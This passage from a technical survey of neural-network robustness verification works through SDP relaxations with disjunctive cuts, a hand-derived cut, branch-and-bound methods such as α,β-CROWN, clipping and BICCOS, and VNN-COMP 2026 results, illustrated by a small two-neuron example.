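The simplest way to use the disjunction is to solve one SDP per piece and take the lowest bound. In the running example, with the range of x divided into pieces, the secant on [a, b] limits the length of the vector of x to √((a + b)x − ab). The activation z1 can then rise to half the sum of x and this length, while z2 can stay at its true value. For a given x in the piece, the lowest margin is

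0.6 − (x + √((a + b)x − ab))/2 + 2·ReLU(x − 1/2).

If the verifier splits the range at 0, the piece [−1, 0] has a bound of 0.475 and the piece [0, 1] has a bound of about −0.004. The overall bound is therefore about −0.004, just too low to verify the network. The table gives the results for other divisions. Its last column is the total area between the secants and the parabola, which measures how many false pairs (t, T) the secants allow.

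| Division of [−1, 1] | Bound | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One piece | −0.15 | 1.33 |
| Two equal pieces | −0.004 | 0.33 |
| Three equal pieces | 0.061 | 0.15 |
| Four equal pieces | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Five equal pieces | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| Two pieces, split at 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

Three equal pieces are enough to verify the network, and four give the exact minimum. Five pieces give a weaker bound than four, although their secants lie closer to the parabola overall, because the secants have no error at dividing points. With four pieces, x = 1/2 is a dividing point, but with five it lies inside the piece [0.2, 0.6]. Adding dividing points can never lower the bound, but moving existing ones can.

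### Where to divide the range

Ma and Sojoudi prove that equal pieces give "the best approximation" for a given number of dividing points. They minimise the area in the last column. A piece of width w contributes w³/6 to this area, and a sum of cubes with a fixed total width is smallest when the widths are equal. The proposition is correct for the area but does not extend to the bound. In the running example, splitting at 1/2 leaves 75% more false area than the equal split at 0, yet it closes the whole gap, while the equal split fails to verify the network. The bound depends on the secant's error at the points where the margin is low, and the error elsewhere may not matter.

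Saxena and colleagues instead split the range in two at the value of t in the current solution. The secants have no error there, so if the current solution violates the φ-cut, it is infeasible in both pieces. With equal pieces, it can remain feasible, because it may violate the φ-cut by less than the secant's error. Equal pieces make sense when nothing is known about where the solution will lie, but here the algorithm has just computed it. In the running example, the current SDP solution has x = 1/2, and splitting there gives the exact bound with only two pieces, partly because the true worst case also happens to be at x = 1/2. In general, the solution moves after each split and the verifier has to split again.

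Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, study a closely related method, which divides the set of inputs and solves a relaxation on each part. They show that a suitable finite partition removes the error of the linear relaxation. In the running example, the parts [−1, 0], [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1] do this, because both neurons are linear on each part. Such partitions can have far too many parts for real networks, so they look for the best division into two. Finding the division that minimises the actual error of the linear relaxation is NP-hard, so they minimise a worst-case upper bound on the error instead. For the SDP, they prove that a uniform grid along a given direction minimises an upper bound on how far the solution can be from rank one, which is again a substitute for the actual error.

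### One linear cut for all the pieces

The number of separate SDPs grows exponentially with the number of directions split. Disjunctive programming avoids this growth by searching for a single linear inequality that holds on every piece. Adding this inequality to the original SDP keeps it a single convex problem.

Balas's main theorem describes the convex hull of a union of polyhedra. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of points from the separate polyhedra, so the description gives each polyhedron its own copy of the variables, scaled by that polyhedron's weight. The copies must add up to the point, and the weights must add up to 1. The size of the description grows only linearly with the number of polyhedra. Eliminating the copies gives the inequalities that hold on the whole union, all of which can be described using multipliers.

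For verification, collect all the entries of x and X in one vector χ, and let χ* be the current solution. Write the linear constraints of the relaxation as Aχ ≥ b and the extra constraints of piece i as Dᵢχ ≥ dᵢ. The inequality αᵀχ ≥ β holds on piece i if there are nonnegative multipliers λᵢ and μᵢ such that

α = Aᵀλᵢ + Dᵢᵀμᵢ and β ≤ bᵀλᵢ + dᵢᵀμᵢ.

This holds because multiplying the constraints by their multipliers and adding them up gives αᵀχ on the left and at least β on the right. Balas proved that every valid inequality for a union of nonempty polyhedra arises in this way.

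The cut-generating linear program searches for the coefficients and the multipliers together:

minimise αᵀχ* − β, subject to both conditions for every i = 1, …, Q, all multipliers nonnegative, and a weighted sum of the multipliers equal to 1.

If the minimum is negative, then αᵀχ* < β, so the current solution violates the inequality. The inequality is a valid cut because every true computation lies in one of the pieces and therefore satisfies it. If the minimum is zero or positive, no valid cut for these pieces removes the current solution, because it already lies in their convex hull. Without the last condition, the normalisation, scaling up a violated cut would lower the objective without limit. The normalisation also influences which cut the program selects, and Saxena and colleagues found that it strongly affects the cuts' strength and numerical stability.

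Ma and Sojoudi state a slightly different program that only requires α to be at least Aᵀλᵢ + Dᵢᵀμᵢ in every entry. Balas gives this form for problems with nonnegative variables. It can produce an invalid cut if some entry of χ is negative in a true computation, so the verifier must first shift the inputs to make them nonnegative.

### A cut worked out by hand

For the running example, split the range of x at 1/2. The secants are X(x, x) ≤ 1/2 − x/2 on the left piece and X(x, x) ≤ 3x/2 − 1/2 on the right piece. Multiply each secant by 1 and add twice one of the linear constraints on z2:

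- on the left piece, (1/2 − x/2 − X(x, x)) + 2·z2 ≥ 0;
- on the right piece, (3x/2 − 1/2 − X(x, x)) + 2(z2 − x + 1/2) ≥ 0.

Both simplify to the same inequality,

X(x, x) ≤ 1/2 − x/2 + 2·z2,

which is therefore valid for the whole network. The SDP's solutions with x = 1/2, X(x, x) = 1 and z2 = 0 violate it, since the right-hand side is only 1/4. Adding this one cut to the SDP raises the bound from −0.15 to the exact value, 0.1, as solving the two pieces separately does.

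The cut depends on the constraints on z2. In x and X(x, x) alone, the current point (1/2, 1) is a weighted average of (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which both occur in true computations, so any linear inequality in these two variables that removes it also removes at least one of them. But at x = 1 the network has z2 = 1/2, while the current solution has z2 = 0, and the cut uses this difference.

Burer and Saxena illustrate the same effect with a small quadratic problem. It has three variables between 0 and 4 and the constraint 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 35. The SDP solution has x = (4, 4, 3.75) and X₃₃ = 15, although 3.75² is only 14.0625. The secant on the whole range, X₃₃ ≤ 4x₃, holds with equality, so it does not remove this solution. Splitting the range of x₃ at 2 and combining the two secants with the other constraints gives the cut

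16x₁ + 24x₂ − 58x₃ + 15X₃₃ ≤ 160.

The left-hand side is 167.5 at the current solution. Burer and Saxena show that even the complete convex hull for the bounds on the three variables would contain this solution. Only the general linear constraint rules it out, because it forbids x₃ = 4 when x₁ and x₂ are both 4.

### What a joint cut can lose

A joint cut does not always give as tight a bound as solving the pieces separately. Averaging the hand-made cut with the existing constraint X(x, x) ≤ 1 gives X(x, x) ≤ 3/4 − x/4 + z2. This cut is also valid and removes the current solution, but it raises the bound only to −0.045, which leaves the network unverified. An algorithm that adds one cut at a time may therefore need several rounds to reach the bound that solving two separate SDPs gives directly.

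Even all the joint cuts together can be weaker. Ma and Sojoudi describe Aχ ≥ b as a reformulation of the SDP's constraints, reasoning that lifting makes every constraint linear. But P ⪰ 0 means that vᵀPv ≥ 0 for every vector v, which is infinitely many linear inequalities, and a linear program can include only finitely many. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this and use a linear outer approximation, a larger polyhedron that contains the relaxation. The cuts stay valid because any inequality that holds on the polyhedron also holds on the relaxation inside it, but the program may miss some cuts.

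Adding the term 0.4x to the margin in the running example shows a small loss of this kind. The exact minimum becomes 0.2. Splitting at 0 and solving an SDP for each half gives a bound of 0.196, while adding every joint cut that follows from the same split and the SDP's linear constraints gives 0.192. The bound from joint cuts is weaker because only the average of the points from the two halves has to satisfy P ⪰ 0, whereas the separate SDPs require it in each half.

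### The algorithm and its guarantees

Ma and Sojoudi's full procedure repeats the following steps up to a set number of times:

1. Solve the SDP, including any cuts found so far.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of X − xxᵀ whose eigenvalues exceed a chosen threshold, and use each one as a direction φ.
3. For each direction, solve two auxiliary SDPs to find the range of φᵀx.
4. Divide this range into equal pieces and solve the cut-generating linear program.
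5. If its minimum is negative, keep the cut.

The running example used the direction of x to keep the arithmetic simple, whereas the algorithm would choose the eigenvector direction 2x + z1. The last two steps are needed because a large eigenvalue means only that the current solution violates the φ-cut. The solution may still satisfy every linear cut from the secants, as it did with the single secant in Burer and Saxena's example.

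The total work in one iteration grows with the number of directions times the number of pieces, not exponentially, because each linear program handles only one direction. The work does grow exponentially if an exact answer is required. Ma and Sojoudi say their method takes exponential time in the worst case, since most of their proofs apply only as the number of pieces goes to infinity.

In their main theorem, Ma and Sojoudi state that no iteration worsens the bound, because the algorithm keeps earlier cuts, and that the bound never passes the exact minimum, because every cut is valid. They also state that the bound converges to the exact minimum if the eigenvalue threshold is zero and the numbers of iterations and pieces both go to infinity.

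The proof of convergence has a gap. It assumes that whenever the current solution violates the φ-cut for an eigenvector, a valid cut exists, given enough pieces. In the earlier example of a single neuron z = ReLU(y) with y in [−1, 1] and margin y/2 − z, one optimal SDP solution has y = 0, z = 1/2 and X(y, y) = 1. This solution is the average of the true computations at y = −1 and y = 1. It violates X(y, y) ≤ y², but any linear inequality that holds for both true computations also holds for their average, so no number of pieces can produce a cut that removes it. The bound is already exact in this case, so the missing cut does not loosen it, but the proof does not cover other cases in which no cut exists.

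Ma and Sojoudi's linear program, as they write it, contains only the constraints of the original SDP, so later cuts cannot build on earlier ones. The theorem of Saxena and colleagues on imposing φ-cuts in sequence, described earlier, suggests that this is a limitation. It gives the exact hull after finitely many steps, but each step starts from the hull that the previous one produced. In their experiments, Saxena and colleagues copied the current relaxation, with its cuts, into the linear program after every third iteration. They did not update it more often because preliminary tests showed that cuts built on too many layers of earlier cuts cause numerical problems.

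### Evidence from general quadratic problems

The most extensive tests of these cuts used optimisation problems from GLOBALLib, a public collection, rather than neural networks. Saxena and colleagues selected problems with at most 50 variables. On 129 of them, a linear relaxation with products of the variable bounds left a gap. The table shows the average share of this gap that different cuts closed, with a limit of one hour per problem. The convex cuts approximate the SDP condition by requiring t² ≤ T in selected directions.

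| Cuts added | Average gap closed |
|---|---|
| Convex cuts only | 24.80% |
| Convex cuts and single secants | 44.40% |
| Disjunctive cuts only | 41.54% |
| Convex cuts and disjunctive cuts | 76.49% |
| The same, with additional narrow directions | 80.86% |

Single secants and disjunctive cuts start from the same eigenvectors and φ-cuts. Burer and Saxena attribute the difference between 44.40% and 76.49% to the way the linear program combines the disjunction with the problem's other constraints. Removing the convex cuts weakens the bound about as much as replacing the disjunctive cuts with single secants, so neither half of X = xxᵀ helps much without the other. On some problems the convex cuts alone closed none of the gap, but adding disjunctive cuts closed more than 99% of it.

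The narrow directions in the last row are meant to improve on eigenvectors, which are computed without the constraints that determine the range of φᵀx. A secant's error grows with the square of its width, so a direction with a shorter range gives a better approximation for the same number of pieces. Saxena and colleagues therefore solve a mixed-integer program that combines eigenvectors into directions with short ranges. This improved on plain eigenvectors by only about four percentage points on average, but by more than ten on some problems. Ma and Sojoudi did not adopt this refinement.

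### The experiments on Iris

Ma and Sojoudi tested their algorithm, with up to ten iterations, on networks that classify Iris flowers from four measurements. The networks were 99% accurate on test data. Each input could change by 0.15 for the networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, and by 0.075 for those with 15. They compared the algorithm with the basic SDP and with a penalty method that changes the objective instead of adding cuts. The table gives the share of inputs each method certified. Q controls the number of pieces.

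| Hidden layers | Q | SDP | Disjunctive cuts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The cuts clearly helped on the deeper networks, where the basic SDP certified nothing, but how much they help in general is much less certain. The paper does not state how many inputs the percentages cover. They are all multiples of 20%, and the plots and running times cover five inputs per network, so the percentages may come from the same five inputs, with 80% meaning four of them.

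Ma and Sojoudi also take the two rows for 15 layers as evidence that a larger Q helps, but these rows probably do not use the same networks or inputs. The basic SDP does not depend on Q, yet its average trace gap is 491.71 in one row and 513.71 in the other. The claim is still plausible, because 20 equal pieces contain all the dividing points of 5 equal pieces.

The trace gap is the sum of the eigenvalues of X − xxᵀ. It is zero if and only if every vector in the SDP solution lies along e, in which case the relaxation is exact. The table shows the average gap for each method.

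| Hidden layers | Q | SDP | Disjunctive cuts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.48 |
| 10 | 5 | 31.15 | 27.09 | 20.42 |
| 15 | 5 | 491.71 | 61.1 | 228.68 |
| 15 | 20 | 513.71 | 70.05 | 198.79 |

For the network with 5 hidden layers, the SDP was almost exact without any cuts. With 10 layers, the cuts reduced the trace gap by only 13% but raised the certified share from 0% to 80%. The penalty method reduced the trace gap by a third but certified nothing. The trace gap adds up the errors in all directions, and many of these errors have little effect on the margin, so the trace gap is a poor guide to whether a method will verify a network.

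The basic SDP is also a weak baseline because it omits the upper edges of the triangle relaxation and the products of different neurons' constraints. Ma and Sojoudi's experiments do not show whether adding these simpler, convex constraints would have certified the same inputs without any disjunction.

### Cost and scale

For the network with 10 hidden layers, each of the five inputs took 143 to 166 seconds, and solving the cut-generating linear programs accounted for about 60% of this time. Ma and Sojoudi argue that the method could scale to larger datasets if someone developed a specialised solver for these programs, which are large but sparse.

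The linear programs grow quickly with the number of variables, however, because the vector χ has an entry for every pair. An MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has 1,284 inputs and activations, so χ has about 826,000 distinct entries. The linear program needs one equation per entry for every piece, or about 16.5 million equations for 20 pieces. A faster linear solver would also not reduce the time needed to solve the two auxiliary SDPs, each as large as the original, that every direction requires.

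Lan and colleagues (2023) attribute the method's limited scalability to the large number of linear cuts and to the global SDP, which has one matrix P for the whole network. LayerSDP's smaller matrices do not combine easily with Ma and Sojoudi's cuts, because an eigenvector of X − xxᵀ usually has nonzero entries in every layer, so its secant involves products of neurons from distant layers.

No published test contradicts this criticism. Anderson and colleagues' partitioning experiments also used Iris classifiers, along with networks of increasing width and depth. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Ma and Sojoudi's method among the SDP-based verifiers and describes them all as computationally prohibitive for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware acceleration. The Iris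 results are therefore evidence that disjunctive cuts can close a gap that the basic SDP leaves open, but not that they are practical for image classifiers.

Experience with integer programs suggests that cuts work best when combined with another method. Balas notes that no known cutting-plane method can solve large, hard integer programs by itself. Repeated cuts flatten the feasible region around the current solution and make the computation numerically unstable. The first successful solver based on his cuts therefore alternated between adding cuts and splitting the problem into cases, most often generating cuts at only one in eight subproblems. Of the four solvers compared, it was the only one to solve all 29 test problems.

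## Branching on neurons

The solver that alternated between cuts and case splitting was built for integer programs, and verifying a ReLU network is also an integer program. The most widely used non-convex constraint in verification requires the on/off variable of each unstable neuron to equal 0 or 1. Verifiers enforce it by searching through cases, without needing lifting or secant pieces.

### The mixed-integer encoding

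For an unstable neuron with input y between l and u, the encoding is

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

Only the last condition is non-convex and, as mentioned earlier, relaxing it gives back the triangle. To see why, let a take any value between 0 and 1. The third condition then requires a ≥ z/u, and the fourth requires a ≤ (y − l − z)/(−l). Some a meets both requirements exactly when

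z/u ≤ (y − l − z)/(−l).

Multiplying both sides by the positive number −l·u and collecting the terms in z gives z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. Any improvement over the triangle therefore comes from requiring a to be 0 or 1.

The values of l and u affect the computed minimum only while a is relaxed. The running example has the neurons z1 = ReLU(x) and z2 = ReLU(x − 1/2), with x in [−1, 1], and the margin 0.6 − z1 + 2·z2. If a verifier used the crude bounds −2 and 2 for the first neuron, the 0/1 encoding would still give the exact minimum of 0.1, but the relaxed encoding would give −0.65 instead of −0.15.

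A stronger encoding relaxes to the convex hull over all the separate inputs to the neuron's weighted sum. In *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, Carrasco and Muñoz (2024) extended such hulls from ReLU to S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid. Their recursive formula needs at most a single one-dimensional hull for each input.

### Branch and bound

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, used the mixed-integer encoding to derive a family of search algorithms, and showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases. The search starts with the whole problem as its only case and repeats these steps:

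1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for a case.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the case, because it contains no violation.
3. Otherwise, run the network on an input from the case. If the margin is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search ends.
4. If the case is still open, choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two. One new case has y ≤ 0 and z = 0, and the other has y ≥ 0 and z = y.

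The network is verified when no cases remain.

In the running example the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on the first neuron. If the neuron is off, the margin is 0.6 + 2·z2, which is at least 0.6. If it is on, the margin is 0.6 − x + 2·z2. Since z2 is at least 0 and at least x − 1/2, the lowest value is 0.1, at x = 1/2. Both bounds are positive, and the smaller, 0.1, is the exact minimum margin. The second neuron remains unstable in the second case but needs no split, because minimising the margin pushes z2 down to its true value.

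Each split creates two cases, and every true computation belongs to at least one of them. The lowest bound over all cases, open and discarded, is therefore a valid lower bound on the margin throughout the search, even if the verifier runs out of time.

The search is also complete, because a linear program gives the exact minimum once every neuron in a case is fixed. However, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and 30 unstable neurons allow more than a billion cases. In practice, the verifier discards many cases long before it has fixed every neuron. Other cases contain no inputs. In the running example, having the first neuron off and the second on would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1/2.

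The same search can split the input ranges instead. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that this is inefficient when there are many inputs, and that splitting neurons is far more efficient. Input splitting remains common for networks with few inputs, such as the collision avoidance networks, which have five.

### Choosing the neuron

A poor choice of neuron can double the number of cases without improving the bound. Trying every possible split first would take too long, so verifiers rely on estimates. One rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable neuron using a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these scores to shortlist neurons, then simulates one split for each. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), FSB with a short list is the default in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics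 processors (GPUs). Marabou, another widely used verifier, instead estimates each neuron's effect on the total amount by which the current solution violates the ReLU constraints, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains.

In the running example, if the verifier splits on the second neuron and keeps the first neuron's triangle unchanged, the bound stays at −0.15 in both new cases.

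### Making each case cheap

Solving a linear program for every case would be too slow for large networks. α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation instead, the method mentioned earlier that substitutes one layer into the next. Working backwards from the margin, it replaces an unstable neuron's activation with the upper edge of the triangle if its coefficient is negative, and with a lower line αy if it is positive. In the running example, the margin is then at least

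0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2α(x − 1/2) = 0.1 − α + (2α − 1/2)x.

The minimum of this expression over [−1, 1] is 0.1 − α − |2α − 1/2|. It equals −0.4 for α = 0 and −2.4 for α = 1. The best choice is α = 1/4, which gives −0.15, the same bound as the linear program. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any time.

The β in the name refers to multipliers for the split constraints. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron and considers the case x ≤ 1/2, where z2 = 0. The margin is at least 0.1 − x/2, which has a minimum of −0.4 over [−1, 1], but this occurs at x = 1, outside the case. Adding β(x − 1/2), with β ≥ 0, keeps the bound valid because this term is never positive when x ≤ 1/2. With β = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.15.

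The bound is still negative because the first neuron's triangle was built for x in [−1, 1]. With the range [−1, 1/2], its upper edge becomes z1 ≤ (x + 1)/3, and the bound rises to 0.1. In the other case, x is at least 1/2, so the first neuron is always on and the margin is x − 0.4, which is also at least 0.1. Splitting on the second neuron therefore also closes the gap, provided the verifier updates the first neuron's bounds.

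Existing verifiers usually skipped this update because a large network has so many hidden neurons. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) found two ways to do it with less computation. Both start by expressing each split as a linear constraint on the inputs.

*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying one such constraint. A simple formula gives the new limits for each input. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while propagating all the bounds again could take 10 seconds.

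*Complete clipping* uses the constraint directly and finds the multiplier that gives the best bound for each selected neuron. With one constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of the multiplier, so the method can find the maximum by sorting the breakpoints. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. At similar accuracy, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a commercial linear programming solver stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds.

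Reducing the number of cases does not always save time. The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without complete clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits inputs. The times are totals over the queries that each version verified.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
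| Collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On the first benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%. On the third, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer. Relaxed clipping left more cases on that benchmark but finished in 1,166 seconds. Complete clipping helps most in very long searches. On one of two quadrotor control problems, α,β-CROWN without clipping reached the three-day limit, while relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. On the larger problem, only complete clipping finished, in about 29 hours.

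Clipping works with linear constraints on a box, but in control problems the set of allowed inputs may be non-convex, such as the region around a docking station with the station cut out. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides such a region into a few convex pieces. Bound propagation produces one linear bound for a box around the whole region, and a small linear program then finds that bound's exact minimum over each piece. In a spacecraft example with four pieces, the minimum of one such bound over the box was −23.1, at a corner outside the region. Its minimum over the region itself was 0.82, which verified the corresponding condition without any splitting.

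On the hardest region tested, this reduced the number of cases by a factor of 47. The non-convexity adds little work here because the region has few pieces and the linear programs are used only for the final bound, not for every hidden neuron.

### Learning cuts from discarded cases

Ordinary branch and bound makes no further use of a case once it is discarded. Suppose a verifier has discarded the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any violation must then have at least one of them on, so the verifier can add the cut a1 + a3 ≥ 1 everywhere else. This is the idea behind BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. If a discarded case fixes the neurons in a set P on and those in a set N off, the cut is

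Σ aᵢ over P − Σ aᵢ over N ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Among 0/1 values, it excludes exactly the combinations that belong to the discarded case.

Such a cut may remove true computations, so it is not a valid constraint in the sense used so far. It cannot hide a violation, though, because it removes only computations whose margin the verifier has already proved positive. The minimum over the remaining computations may be higher than the network's true minimum, so a valid lower bound on the margin must also account for the bounds of the discarded cases.

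Used as it stands, the cut achieves nothing in the search that produced it. If the verifier split on neuron 1 first, every case with that neuron on already has a1 = 1. Every remaining case with neuron 1 off has a3 = 1. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut:

1. Score each split by how much it raised the bound when the verifier made it.
2. Keep the splits whose multipliers are positive, and drop some of the lowest-scoring others.
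3. Compute the bound again with the remaining splits. If it still verifies the case, the shorter list gives a stronger cut.
4. Repeat until the check fails.

For example, if turning neuron 3 off is enough alone to verify the case, the cut becomes a3 ≥ 1. This keeps neuron 3 on throughout the rest of the search, including the half where neuron 1 is on. A cut on two neurons excludes a quarter of the on/off combinations, while a cut on ten excludes only one in 1,024.

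BICCOS explores cases with few splits first, since they give shorter cuts. Before the main search, it can build several small search trees that split on different neurons, because a cut found in one tree applies in the others. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a general mixed-integer solver, which may not find any in time for a large network. Both methods add the cuts to bound propagation through additional multipliers, so neither needs a linear programming solver to compute the bounds.

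On an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, BICCOS verified 54.5% of images. Branch and bound without cuts verified 47.5%, GCP-CROWN verified 49%, and the upper limit on the verified share was 65%. Zhou, Brix and colleagues' own comparison does not support their claim that searching over several trees significantly improves performance. Adding this search to the basic version of BICCOS raised the verified share on two of ten benchmarks, by half a percentage point each, and lowered it on four. The basic version already verified 52% on the CIFAR-10 network, so the shortened cuts account for most of the gain. The 54.5% figure comes from an automatic configuration that can also add the mixed-integer solver's cuts.

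Cuts and clipping can work together. The next table shows how many queries each of these four methods verified in the Clip-and-Verify experiments, which ran them all on the same hardware. The last column is an upper limit for any verifier.

| Benchmark | No cuts or clipping | BICCOS | Clipping | Both | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
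| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Combining clipping with cuts gave the best results on all four benchmarks. Clipping helped more than cuts on cifar100 and tinyimagenet, the two benchmarks with the largest networks, and cuts helped more on oval22. On cifar100, the combination closed only about a quarter of the distance to the limit.

The cut a1 + a3 ≥ 1 can also be read as the logical clause "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on". The verifier NeuralSAT learns clauses from failed branches, a technique from logical satisfiability solvers. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) likewise records conflicts between neuron states and reuses them.

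### Tighter bounds for each case

A verifier can also spend more time bounding each case, which may reduce the number of cases it needs. If every case splits, each extra level of branching doubles the number of cases, so a bound that takes 1,000 times as long to compute must save about ten levels to keep the total time the same.

Joint bounds on several neurons do not always meet this standard. In the BICCOS comparisons, MN-BaB, a verifier that computes them in every case, verified 42.5% of images on one CIFAR-10 network, in 68 seconds on average. Branch and bound with ordinary bound propagation verified 45.5% in about 5 seconds, although its time limit was a third as long.

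*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* uses the scores that normally decide which neuron to split to choose a few neurons for joint bounds, since these scores identify the neurons whose relaxation is too loose. Adding the method to Marabou let it solve 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks and reduced the running time by 17%. However, Marabou was a modest baseline, as it had verified none of the cifar100 or tinyimagenet queries in the 2024 verification competition.

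Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, combined branch and bound with an SDP. They started from LayerSDP, which has one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, and looked for the directions in which its solution can violate the ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0. The quadratic part of this equation has a symmetric matrix Q with at most one negative eigenvalue. Let v be the corresponding eigenvector. If vᵀXv = (vᵀx)² holds for every neuron's v, the relaxation is exact:

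1. Let M = X − xxᵀ, which is positive semidefinite. The negative eigenvalue contributes nothing to ⟨Q, M⟩ because vᵀMv = 0, and the other eigenvalues contribute nonnegative amounts. So ⟨Q, M⟩ ≥ 0.
2. Replacing X with xxᵀ in the lifted ReLU equation therefore cannot raise its left-hand side, which was zero. Hence z(z − y) ≤ 0.
3. The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y give z(z − y) ≥ 0, so the product is zero and z = ReLU(y).

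This takes one direction per neuron, whereas the φ-cuts described earlier need one per input. For an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, that means 500 directions instead of 784.

The equation for v is non-convex, so Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio replace it with the secant over the whole range of vᵀx. In the running example, v points along x + 0.41·z1 for the first neuron, and the secant leaves the bound at −0.15. The SDP's values for x, z1 and their products are an average of the true values at x = −1 and x = 1, so no valid linear constraint on these values alone can exclude them, and branching is needed to close the gap. Lan et al. prove that the bound is at least as tight as LayerSDP's at every iteration and can, in principle, converge to the exact minimum.

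It also reports higher verified accuracy than its baselines at an acceptable computational overhead. But solving an SDP leaves little time for branching. The basic SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues took about 25 minutes per image, while branch and bound with bound propagation averaged 8 to 9 seconds, including all the splits, on the cifar100 and tinyimagenet queries it verified. This comparison is rough because the hardware and networks differ.

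A compromise is to use an SDP to derive better linear bounds and then propagate those. This helps most when the allowed inputs form a ball, which means the limit is on the total length of the perturbation instead of on the change to each pixel. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids this enlargement and can tighten the linear bounds by a factor of up to √n. But after each layer it encloses the possible values in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be much too large if the weights stretch some directions more than others.

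Chiu and colleagues' affine-image propagation keeps the stretched and rotated shape instead. Using this shape exactly would require a large semidefinite condition, so they replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check. The bounds stay valid but may be somewhat looser. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods. With branch and bound, the gains were 27 to 63.5 points. These results are for ball-shaped input sets. Ordinary bound propagation works much better when each pixel has its own limit.

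### Which approach leads

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline. PyRAT's zonotopes are sets obtained by applying a linear map to a box.

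| Tool | Score | Safe queries proved | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | Bound propagation, cuts, branch and bound |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | Several kinds of bounds, branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | Zonotopes, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | Clause learning, branch and bound |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | Bound propagation without branching |

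α,β-CROWN also won the second track. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported the team's fourth consecutive victory, and it won again in 2025, so 2026 was its sixth. Vibecheck came within 3% of its score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had created that tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

SuperSimple proved about a quarter as many queries as the winner. Branching explains part of the difference, but SuperSimple also ran without a GPU. NeuralSAT proved more queries than PyRAT but scored lower. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, and the rules deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one.

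Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions an SDP. The time limits, 20 seconds per query on one benchmark and 116 seconds on another, favour fast bounds and are too short for most of the SDP methods described so far.

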